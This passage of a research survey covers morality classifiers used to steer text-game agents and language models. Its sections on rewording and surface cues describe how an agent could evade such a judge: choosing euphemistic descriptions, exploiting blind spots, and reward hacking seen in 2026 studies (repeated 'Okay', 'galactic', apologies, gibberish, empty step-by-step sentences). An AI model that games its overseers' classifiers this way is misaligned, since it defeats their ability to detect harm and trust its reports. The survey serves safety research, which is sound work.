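In Jiminy Cricket, the agents trained with the classifier in place. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of adding the classifier only after training. The study used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a short list of choices instead of typing commands. Annotators labelled the choices for deception, killing, stealing and other violations, and for power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

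The researchers trained a separate agent for each of ten games, for 50,000 steps, with game points as the only reward. They also trained classifiers on other games in the benchmark, one for each kind of violation. These classifiers read the scene as well as the choice. At each scene, the steered agent then chose act a with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

where P_agent comes from the trained agent's Q-values and P_classifier favours acts with low violation scores. The formula works like a weighted coin. With probability α the agent lets the classifier choose, and otherwise it follows what it learned in training.

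Violation scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. Each steered or oracle agent was steered against only one kind of violation, so their figures for all violations are averages across these agents, and their figures for killing come from the ones steered against killing.

| Agent | Game points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
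| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with a classifier | 27.7% | 106 | 102 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 104 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 101 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 50 |
| Oracle | 13.1% | 82 | 30 |

Training for points increased harm much more here than in Jiminy Cricket. It more than doubled the agent's points and raised violations by 62%. But these averages come from only ten games, and the results varied widely between games. For the agent trained on points, the standard deviation of the killing score was 190, larger than the average score.

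Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering an agent after training outperforms training it with a classifier. Steered agents do commit slightly fewer violations, but they earn far fewer points. With α = 1 the classifier makes every choice, and the agent earns no more than one that chooses at random. The fairest comparison is at α = 0.2, where the steered agent has the same violation score as the one trained with a classifier but earns 19.2% of the points instead of 27.7%. Even a small α disrupts long plans, since at α = 0.2 there is an 89% chance that the classifier decides at least one of ten consecutive choices. Steered agents do better on the particular violation they target, as the killing scores at α = 1 show. Developers also don't have to retrain them whenever the rules change, which was the main purpose of the method.

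### What the classifiers in MACHIAVELLI missed

The MACHIAVELLI classifiers caught 89.6% of violations on average (their recall), but they also raised many false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged only 24.4%. For killing, the published recall and F1 imply that about one alarm in nine was correct.

When each agent is scored only on the kind of violation it was steered against, the figures for the ten kinds average 68 with the classifiers and 34 with the oracle, so the classifiers left twice as much of the targeted harm. The gap was widest for unfair treatment, at 90 against 23, where the classifier was right only 67% of the time. The overall figures of 95 and 82 understate the difference because they also count violations the agent wasn't steered against, and an agent steered against theft may go on lying and killing.

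High recall didn't guarantee a small gap. The classifier for stealing caught 97.6% of thefts, but the agent steered by it still had a stealing score of 71, against 43 with the oracle. This can happen because the agent can still choose flagged acts. It picks acts at random with probability proportional to exp(−s), where s is the act's violation score. Suppose a theft scores 2 and the only alternative, a harmless act that the classifier wrongly flags, scores 1. The classifier has caught the theft and correctly scored it as worse, but the agent still steals 27% of the time.

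Steering against one violation could also increase another. Across the steered agents, Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying. They suggest that scenes often offer deception as a milder alternative to killing. A developer who tracked only killing would count this as an improvement. It may well be one, but part of the harm has moved to acts the chosen classifier doesn't score.

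### Why a late classifier creates no pressure to adapt

An agent can't learn to exploit a classifier that is added after training. During training, its Q-values depend only on game points, so a harmful act doesn't get a higher value because the classifier would miss it. The Q-values no longer change once the classifier is added. The classifier still shifts the agent's choices towards harms it misses, as policy shaping did in the street-lamp example, but the shift doesn't grow with further play. Researchers can measure the classifier's miss rate on the finished agent's acts and expect that rate to hold in similar scenes.

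When an agent trains with the classifier in place, its Q-values for harmful actions that the classifier misses and the game rewards can keep rising. The same would happen to a steered agent if its developers resumed training with the classifier on. Adding the classifier after training therefore avoids the pressure to adapt to it only while the agent isn't learning, and in MACHIAVELLI it removed most of the agent's learned skill.

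### Missed harm without learned evasion

None of these results shows an agent learning to evade its classifier. To show that, researchers would have to compare the classifier's miss rate on the agent's own harmful acts at the start and end of training. The game benchmarks contain the labels needed for this, but the published results compare only total harm. In Jiminy Cricket, the policy-shaping agent had lower average immorality than CALM at every stage of training. Any evasion was therefore too small to cancel the benefit, but the totals could still hide a gradual rise in the miss rate.

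The agents also had little opportunity to evade the classifiers. They chose from commands that a fixed generator or the game supplied. Those in Jiminy Cricket earned under 4% of the available points, and few got far enough to face a choice between a large reward and an obvious harm. An agent this weak may fail to exploit a classifier's blind spot because it never finds it.

A stronger test would take an agent that writes its own text, train it hard against a morality classifier, and then check the harm with human labels or some other outside measure. A non-exhaustive search found no study that does all of this. The closest study uses single sentences instead of an agent. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to continue stories without describing behaviour that breaks social norms.

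The model wrote one sentence at a time, and a classifier labelled each sentence as breaking a norm or not. For two of the three story collections, the classifier had first been trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other well. When the classifier flagged a sentence, the training procedure added a penalty that made similar sentences less likely. At least three crowdworkers then labelled each sentence in a test sample, and the majority label was used. The table gives the share of sentences that broke a norm before and after training.

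| Stories | By the classifier | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% |
| Plots of popular fiction | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% |
| Everyday life | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% |

On science fiction, norm-breaking fell by 55% according to the classifier but by only 31% according to people. The classifier flagged more sentences than people did before training and fewer afterwards. This shift of 11 percentage points in the difference between their rates is unlikely to be chance. It is more than three standard errors, given that each version of the model supplied 300 sentences and the classifier disagreed with people on about 18% of such sentences. The other two collections show almost no shift, but they had only 50 test sentences from each model, so a shift of similar size could easily have been missed.

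Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier for toxic language. With a model first trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, toxicity fell by 35% according to the classifier and by 13% according to people. Although this classifier measures toxicity rather than morality, the result also suggests that a classifier can overstate improvement.

Training removes the sentences that the classifier flags and leaves those it misses, which would produce this pattern even if the model hadn't found new wording that fools the classifier. Regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise in the score, also predicts it. The training was also light, since Peng and colleagues adjusted only one of the model's 12 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and reduced the penalty with each round. At that level of pressure the classifier was still useful, and people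 found less norm-breaking after training in all three collections.

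## Changing the description of an act

A text classifier scores a description of an act, so rewording the description can change the score even if the act stays the same. How much an agent can gain from this depends on who writes the description. In MACHIAVELLI, the games' authors wrote the choices. In Jiminy Cricket, the agent could choose between wordings only if its generated list of commands included two that did the same thing in the game. A language model that acts through software tools often writes the description itself, for instance in a plan or a summary of its work.

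Suppose three truthful descriptions of a harmful act score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20, and the classifier flags anything above 0.39. The act earns 1 point, a harmless alternative earns 0.8, and each flag costs 0.5. If someone else picks the wording at random, the classifier flags the act two times in three. Its average reward is then 0.67, and the agent learns to prefer the harmless alternative. If the agent picks the wording, it can always use the third description and keep the whole point. The score that matters for an act a is then the lowest one available,

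min f(d), over all descriptions d in D(a)

where D(a) is the set of descriptions the agent could give.

### Agents guided by a children's comic

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) varied the wording of acts while keeping the acts the same. Their classifier was trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, the comic that also supplied training data in the story-writing experiments with GPT-2. The labels come from the characters, since Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text without further training. For each description it gives two numbers, L_norm and L_non, which are its confidence that the behaviour follows a norm and its confidence that the behaviour breaks one.

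The researchers built three small text games. In Playground World, the agent belongs to a sports team and has to put on its gear, join the team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, though the task requires neither. In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. In Clerk World, the agent earns points by finding and stamping forms in a post office. Each time it stops to help someone, one form loses its reward.

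Fifty online workers wrote sentences describing how someone in the agent's role would carry out each act, and the researchers kept three per act. During play, the agent chose among acts but could not choose the wording, because the program drew one of the three descriptions at random for the classifier to score.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using the score:

R′ = R × L_norm

R′ = R × (L_norm − L_non)

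L′ = L × (L_norm − L_non)

The first two change the game reward R. The third, a form of policy shaping, changes the agent's score (logit) for an act from L to L′. The agent then picks each act with probability proportional to exp L′.

In Superhero World, an agent without the classifier learned the shorter, violent route. Agents with either reward rule followed norms almost all the time, while the policy-shaping agent did so more often than not. In Clerk World, however, agents with the reward rules hardly helped anyone. The policy-shaping agent helped much more, which lowered its score to about 40% of the highest score.

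Multiplying the game reward by the classifier score probably explains part of the Clerk World result. Helping someone earns no game reward, so the product is zero whatever the classifier score, and neither reward rule can directly reward it. For the same reason, neither rule directly penalizes a harmful act that earns no game reward. But in Playground World, the agent with the first rule chose norm-following acts about 40% of the time, although the game didn't reward them. This is hard to explain with the printed formula, so the code may differ from it.

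### Scores for mocking, beating and walking south

The paper lists the classifier's average scores for 36 acts. The two scores for each act don't add up to 1, but the higher score shows which way the classifier leans.

| Act | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 |
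| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Only five of the 36 acts lean unacceptable: beating the informant and walking in each of the four compass directions. "Take money" may be innocent, since the label leaves out whose money it is. Mocking people is harder to excuse, but it scored almost the same as paying attention in a meeting.

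Rewording would not have exposed the mocking, because all three descriptions of it scored higher as acceptable than as unacceptable. No description had an unacceptable score above 0.216. The acceptable scores averaged 0.324 with a maximum of 0.364, so none could have been below 0.244. Mocking is therefore a blind spot, a kind of harm the classifier misses systematically.

The verdict on other acts did depend on the description. Beating the informant leaned unacceptable on average, but at least one description made it lean acceptable, since one had an acceptable score of 0.340 and none had an unacceptable score above 0.321. Prompting surrender had the reverse problem, with an unacceptable score of 0.359 for one description and no acceptable score above 0.338. With some pairs of descriptions, the classifier would rate beating an informant as more acceptable than talking a robber into surrendering.

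Al Nahian and colleagues then tested how such differences affect a trained agent. They used the second reward rule and trained agents separately on each of the three sets of descriptions. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced agents that strongly preferred norm-following acts. The third produced an agent that mixed norm-following and norm-breaking acts, because the classifier gave some descriptions in that set the opposite of the researchers' label. The game, its rewards and the learning method were the same each time. The experiment is small, and the paper shows the curves for only one world, but it is direct evidence that wording alone can change which acts an agent learns.

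### A policy-shaping rule that can reverse the verdict

The third rule has a flaw unrelated to wording. When an act's logit L is negative, multiplying it by a negative classifier score gives a positive number, so a score meant to discourage the act makes it more likely.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the agent's choices, so the three rows below start from the same policy, which helps or steals with equal probability. The classifier's difference L_norm − L_non is 2 for helping and −2 for stealing.

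| L for both acts | L′ for helping | L′ for stealing | Chance of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 98% |

The values are invented, and Al Nahian and colleagues don't discuss the problem, but it follows from their formula. It arises even when the classifier approves of both acts. If L is −1 for each act and the differences are 2 and 0.5, the new logits are −2 and −0.5, so the agent is more likely to choose the act the classifier approves of less.

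The paper doesn't report the signs of the logits, so readers can't tell how often this happened. Reversals can't have dominated in Clerk World, because the policy-shaping agent there helped people far more than the other agents did. In Superhero World, they may have contributed to the agent's inconsistency, which Al Nahian and colleagues attribute to misclassified descriptions. The rule used in Jiminy Cricket avoids the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from a flagged act's value, which lowers the value whether it is positive or negative.

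### How far wording moves larger judges

The comic-strip classifier was small, but the much larger Delphi is also inconsistent. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested it with adapted versions of questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Delphi gave negative answers both to the claim that an act can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and to the claim that such an act may be wrong. For the claim that an act can't be wrong if it is a religious tradition, its answers to ten related prompts added up to 3.5 out of 10, compared with 10 out of 10 when the claim was about acts in accordance with scripture. Some people would distinguish scripture from tradition, but a gap this wide suggests that Delphi did not treat religious authority consistently.

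Delphi also rated pulling a switch to send a runaway streetcar towards one person instead of five as acceptable, but not pushing a man in front of it to save the five. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the more violent wording of "push him" may explain the difference. But people also object more to pushing, and the two acts differ in more than wording, so this pair is weak evidence that Delphi is sensitive to phrasing.

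Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that a system like Delphi inevitably depends on how an act is described, because it receives a snippet of text without its context. One of Delphi's published examples is "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", in which the cheeseburger could be the weapon or could belong to the victim. They also cite an experiment in which people chose differently in moral dilemmas when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text.

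Two studies from 2026 measured how presentation affects general-purpose language models. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one language model alter the posts and four others, from 2024 and 2025, decide who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
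|---|---|
| None (the same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| Remove a sentence, or change or add a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Add a persuasive cue | 10.8% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's idiom | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

Trivial edits had no effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but retelling the whole story had a large effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe this as sensitivity to narrative perspective. But the original posts were already in the first person, so a change of person can't explain the 21.3%. The loss of the forum's idiom, or the new closing question, "Am I at fault?", seems a more likely cause.

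Insisting on its innocence may not help an agent, at least with these judges. When the narrator added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. The clarity of the case mattered more. Across all the edits, verdicts that the other person was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time.

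In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur found newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to be much more stable. Five models judged ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. In each mode, every model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs, for a total of 6 reversals in 100 comparisons. With only ten pairs, all written by the experimenter, the true rate could easily be 1% or 15%.

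An agent that can try many wordings could exploit even a 6% rate, just as an agent with many harmful options can exploit a low miss rate. If each rewording had an independent 6% chance of changing the verdict from unacceptable to acceptable, an agent that tried 20 rewordings would have a 71% chance of at least one success.

### People respond to softened wording too

A classifier that imitated human judgment better would still have some of this sensitivity, because people also judge an act more leniently when it is described in milder words. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (2026), Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues had 38 people read 40 short scenarios in three versions. One named the violation plainly, for example with "to lie", one used a euphemism such as "to conceal", and one described acceptable behaviour as a control. On a severity scale from 0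 to 5, the average ratings were 4.09 for the plain version, 3.61 for the euphemism and 0.74 for the control.

The difference of 0.48 was still about 0.4 after Gorodnicheva and colleagues controlled for the length, frequency and emotional tone of the words. Part of it may still come from readers inferring different acts from the different wordings. For example, someone who conceals a fact may only have refused to answer, which many people consider less serious than lying. Euphemisms often leave open a milder reading in this way.

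A classifier trained on such ratings would learn to score the softer version as less serious, in line with human readers' judgments. But a drop from 4.09 to 3.61 leaves an act well above any sensible threshold for wrongness, so euphemism alone would mostly help an agent with acts that were already borderline.

### From sensitivity to exploitation

None of these studies shows an agent learning to describe its harmful acts more favourably. In Al Nahian and colleagues' games, the program selected the wording, and the agents only adapted their acts to it. The studies of Delphi and of newer language models tested judges without training anything against them. To exploit a judge's sensitivity to wording, an agent must control the description, try more than one, and receive a reward that depends on the judge's score.

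The nearest evidence is an experiment in which the judge scored arguments instead of acts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs and rewarded the ones it judged better argued. The answers moved towards the wording that earned reward. Of the features of wording the researchers tracked, "must" and "should" were rewarded most strongly. Their use rose by one standard deviation between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, but only about a quarter of the rise remained after the researchers controlled for answer length.

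The model's moral judgment didn't consistently improve along with its wording. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it accepted a user's framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. So two passes of training were enough for a policy to learn the wording its judge favored. The judge was the model itself, which changed as it trained, so the result may not carry over to a fixed morality classifier.

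A direct test would keep the list of acts fixed and let the agent write the descriptions. At intervals during training, someone else would describe the same acts neutrally, and the researchers would compare the classifier's scores for the two sets of descriptions. If the agent's descriptions of harmful acts scored increasingly well while the neutral ones did not, the agent would have learned to improve its scores through wording.

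### Judging what changed in the world

One remedy is to prevent the agent from controlling the description. A program can record the state of the environment before and after each act and give the judge only the difference. TextWorld, the toolkit used to build Al Nahian and colleagues' games, already reports facts such as whether a drawer is open. The oracle in Jiminy Cricket goes further by giving a theft the same label whatever command led to it.

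Without hand-made labels, something still has to turn the recorded change into text the classifier can read. A fixed template would stop the agent from choosing a favourable wording, but the classifier would be just as sensitive to wording. The agents in Superhero World couldn't control their descriptions either, and one of the three sets of descriptions still led to norm-breaking behaviour. Developers would have to test the template's sentences against human judgments before training.

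A record of changes also leaves out much of what makes an act wrong. "The safe is now open" does not identify the safe's owner, and neither does the command to open it. To distinguish theft from ordinary use, the record has to include ownership and consent. A game can store these as facts, but outside a game they are often disputed. Some harmful acts also consist of words. If an agent lies to a customer, the change is that a message was sent, and a judge has to read the message and know the truth to find the harm.

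Outside a game, nobody can record every change, so the agent would have an incentive to prefer harms the record omits, just as it can prefer harms a classifier misses. For example, a coding agent's log might list every file the agent altered but contain nothing about the people who relied on those files.

Requiring more detailed descriptions could make a judge that must rely on text less susceptible to euphemism. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the narrative*, found that people judged an act more favourably when it was called "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture", but that a more detailed description reduced the effect without eliminating it. Participants also considered both wordings largely truthful, so a check for false statements would probably miss the euphemism.

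Developers could also have a separate model describe each act in several ways and use the worst score. In Superhero World, this would have caught the beating of the informant, but it would also have flagged prompting a surrender and even looking around, because each of these acts had at least one description that leaned unacceptable. It would have missed the mocking in Playground World, which leaned acceptable in every description.

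## Surface cues that raise the score

Rewording can change a classifier's verdict because the classifier relies partly on surface cues, features of wording or style that change the score even when the agent's action stays the same. The classifier learns these cues from training data in which some words correlate with a label without being the reason for it. An agent rewarded for approval can then drift towards those words, even though it isn't trained to deceive.

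### How a classifier learns the wrong words

The best-documented cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined datasets for which crowdworkers read the first sentence and wrote the second. When the first sentence described a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote as a contradiction that she was "not" taking money for them. Enough workers wrote contradictions by adding a negation that "not" became a sign of contradiction. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the second sentence could therefore do well without seeing the first.

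In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the top cues for contradiction in a model that read only the second sentence. Having language models write the data doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artifacts in such data, and classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones. A developer who has a language model write moral stories may only replace one set of cues with another.

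Moral stories could easily contain such cues. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of acceptable and wrong acts, and a kindly word appears in 30% of the acceptable stories and 10% of the wrong ones. A classifier that scores each feature separately should then treat the word as evidence that the act is acceptable and subtract log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, from the logit z. Here z is the logarithm of the odds that the act is wrong, and the probability that it is wrong is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

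| Description | Immorality logit | Probability of "wrong" | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I kept the change she forgot. | 0.8 | 0.69 | flagged |
| I kindly kept the change she forgot. | 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 | 0.43 | passes |

The numbers are invented, but the weight of 1.1 is correct for the classifier's training data. The woman loses the same amount of money in both cases.

One such word keeps only borderline acts from being flagged, those that would score between 0.50 and 0.75 without it. An act with a logit of 3 would drop from 0.95 to 0.87 and still be flagged. At the text-game threshold of 0.39, the classifier would also have flagged the second sentence, but lowering the threshold only moves the vulnerable range, here to scores between 0.39 and 0.66.

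It isn't obvious which correlations count as errors. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry information about the label, so every such correlation is spurious. That seems extreme for morality, since the word "murder" surely carries some information about the verdict, though it doesn't settle it alone ("I read about a murder" is harmless). Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word wouldn't change the label, and that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Counting words in the dataset therefore can't identify the cues, and finding them requires changing a word and asking people whether their verdict changes. It probably would for "without asking" and wouldn't for "kindly".

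### Predictive features that are easy to fake

More careful training for accuracy wouldn't remove the kindly word, because the word really does help to predict the labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument about image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to see. They write the label as y = +1 or −1 and treat a feature as a number f(x) computed from the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

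E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

In the invented dataset, the kindly word has a correlation of 0.25 with the label y, which is +1 for acceptable acts, so it is a useful feature. If everyone who describes a wrong act adds a kindly word and everyone else writes as before, the correlation falls to −0.88. The feature is therefore useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

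To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly so that a trained classifier assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled. A fresh classifier trained on it still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so it must have learned from patterns people couldn't see. The researchers also built a training set limited to the features that a robust classifier used, and ordinary training on it produced a much more robust classifier.

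Other researchers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial inputs use no predictive features at all and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had left open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden features are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Two classifiers trained on the same stories will probably share a predictive cue, so the second is a poor check on the first when an agent exploits that cue. A blind spot in one model's weights is less likely to recur in another model.

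The image results don't transfer directly to text, where changes to the wording are visible. A person who reads enough of an agent's output can notice that all of it has taken on a kindly tone.

### How reinforcement learning finds a cue

Suppose a language model writes 16 descriptions of the same harmful act, which earns one point, and each flag costs half a point. The descriptions differ by chance, and one of them contains the kindly word. Many current systems score each text i by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of its group of G texts:

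Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. If the classifier always accepts the act when the text contains the word, the advantages are as follows.

| Texts with the word, out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage with the word | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
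| 15 | 0.97 | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | – |

The update makes the whole winning text more likely, because the procedure doesn't identify which word made the difference. Over many groups, words that were there by accident appear about as often in losing texts as in winning ones, so their effects roughly cancel. The kindly word appears more often in winning texts, so its effect accumulates. This can happen without the model having any concept of the classifier or any intent to mislead.

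A cue spreads slowly at first. If one text in a hundred contains it, only about 15% of groups of 16 texts include an example, so the model learns nothing about it from most groups. As the cue becomes more common, more groups contain texts both with and without it, and it spreads faster. It can also spread to other prompts, because the same network writes all the answers.

In the last row, every text contains the word, so all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. The model's outputs have lost their variety, and the reward no longer provides a signal to restore it. Even if somebody corrected the classifier at this point, the model would rarely produce a plain description for the new scores to reward. Likewise, training can't reinforce a cue that never appears in the model's samples.

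### Exploited reward models in 2026

The recent evidence for this process comes from reward models, and none of the judges below is a morality classifier.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked how individual cues spread. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to write replies as a counsellor and, in a separate run, to write short stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 32 groups of 16 texts per step. The reward model's score kept rising in both runs, but scores on outside benchmarks rose at first, then fell from 3.69 to 3.37 on a six-point scale for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 for stories.

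Over the counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. One "Okay" does no harm, and a judge that scores replies one at a time can't detect that the previous thousand began the same way. Giving the reward model earlier replies from the same conversation didn't prevent the decline. Retraining it on the failures found so far didn't either, because the model being trained then exploited mostly different ones.

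The habits also appeared in text that the reward model never scored. In the story run, the share of private reasoning that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. A language model assigned the benchmark scores, but ratings of the same counselling conversations by two other models rose and fell in the same way. Outsiders can't fully repeat the counselling half of the work because its data and reward model are private.

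*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more familiar cue. The reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, the language model exploited this, and the training run collapsed. The paper illustrates this with a single case and gives no counts, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often. It also reports that answers to the same prompt became more alike late in training and received nearly identical scores, as in the last row of the table.

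An apology is a plausible surface cue because it is only loosely related to the content of the rest of an answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how language models respond when a user disputes a claim. The models maintained the claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology, compared with 68.1% of replies without one.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a text has to make sense to score highly. They garbled a language model's output before a reward model read it, and trained the language model on the resulting scores. The reward model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Before training, the garbled answers had a mean reward of −18.15, and 1.1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. After training, people would recognize all 800 test answers as nonsense, but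 their mean reward was +43.78 and every one beat GPT-5's answer. GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48.

Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't simply favour nonsense. The search found particular patterns that the model scores highly. However, this was a deliberate attack with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the text didn't have to serve any other purpose. It shows how badly a highly ranked reward model can fail, but not what an ordinary training run would find.

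*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training was enough to exploit process reward models, which score each step of a piece of mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained a small language model on problems from a hard mathematics competition, with a reward model's score as its only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. In that case, the language model had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because the reward model checked for errors and the sentence contained none.

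Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain in the smaller judge's scores came from style. They had the trained model solve new problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is very unlikely to reflect better mathematics, because accuracy was so low. It probably reflects content that the judge scores as progress.

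Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter judges by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. A developer who ran only that check would have concluded that style didn't matter. The 43% comes from a smaller judge, so the results aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a gap of this kind because only the trained solutions were selected for the features a judge overrates.

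### How far this carries over to morality classifiers

A brief search found no study that directly measures how much a morality classifier relies on surface cues, so the case rests on the considerable similarity between morality classifiers and other models trained on labelled text. Morality classifiers also stay fixed while the agent trains, so a cue that raises the score at the first step still raises it at the last. Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdsourced judgments, can use any cue that predicts those judgments. Its trouble with genocide that "creates jobs" looks like an example, since the approving phrase seems to have softened the verdict on an act it can't excuse.

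The labels usually give a verdict without a reason, which may encourage classifiers to learn shortcuts. *RightDiff* (2026) compared two judges trained to pick the better of two answers. One was trained only on which answer won, and the other was also rewarded for giving the right reasons. Both earned similar rewards for their verdicts, but the first judge's reasons matched the reference reasons less and less as training went on. Its shortcuts worked on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones. The RoBERTa classifier's lower accuracy on the filtered ETHICS stories may have a similar cause.

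A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels for single stories can learn to associate a setting, such as a bar, with wrongdoing. A preference reward model compares two answers to the same prompt, so it can't use the topic to decide which is better. The paired short stories in ETHICS offer some protection, because a word that appears in both halves of a pair can't predict the label, but the long Reddit stories aren't paired.

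Short inputs give an agent less room to raise the score with surface cues. In one of Zhang and colleagues' two attacks, the nonsense text scored only about +7 on average when cut to 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at the full 2,048. A text-game command has only a handful of words, and the game has to be able to parse it, so adding "kindly" might get the command rejected. The same limit applies to any text that has to do something to earn its reward. An agent that submits a separate summary of its work doesn't have this constraint and can make the summary as long as the judge accepts.

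A threshold limits the damage because adding kindly words brings no further benefit once an act passes, whereas a reward model rewards every increase in the score. It also gives no reward for a change that falls just short, which makes combinations of weak cues harder to find. This protection disappears if the designer penalizes the raw probability instead. In the toy example, the first kindly word lowers that probability from 0.69 to 0.43, and a second with the same weight would lower it to 0.20, so each would reduce the penalty.

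Testing whether a classifier relies on cues would take little work. Researchers could add words such as "kindly" or "sorry" to descriptions of harmful acts, confirm with people that the verdict should stay the same, and measure how far the classifier's score moves. They could also delete the words that name the act, as in the experiment that left out the first sentence, and train a new classifier on what is left. If it still predicted the labels well, the dataset would contain cues. To find out whether agents exploit them, researchers would then have to count those words in an agent's text during training.

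### Do larger judges rely less on cues?

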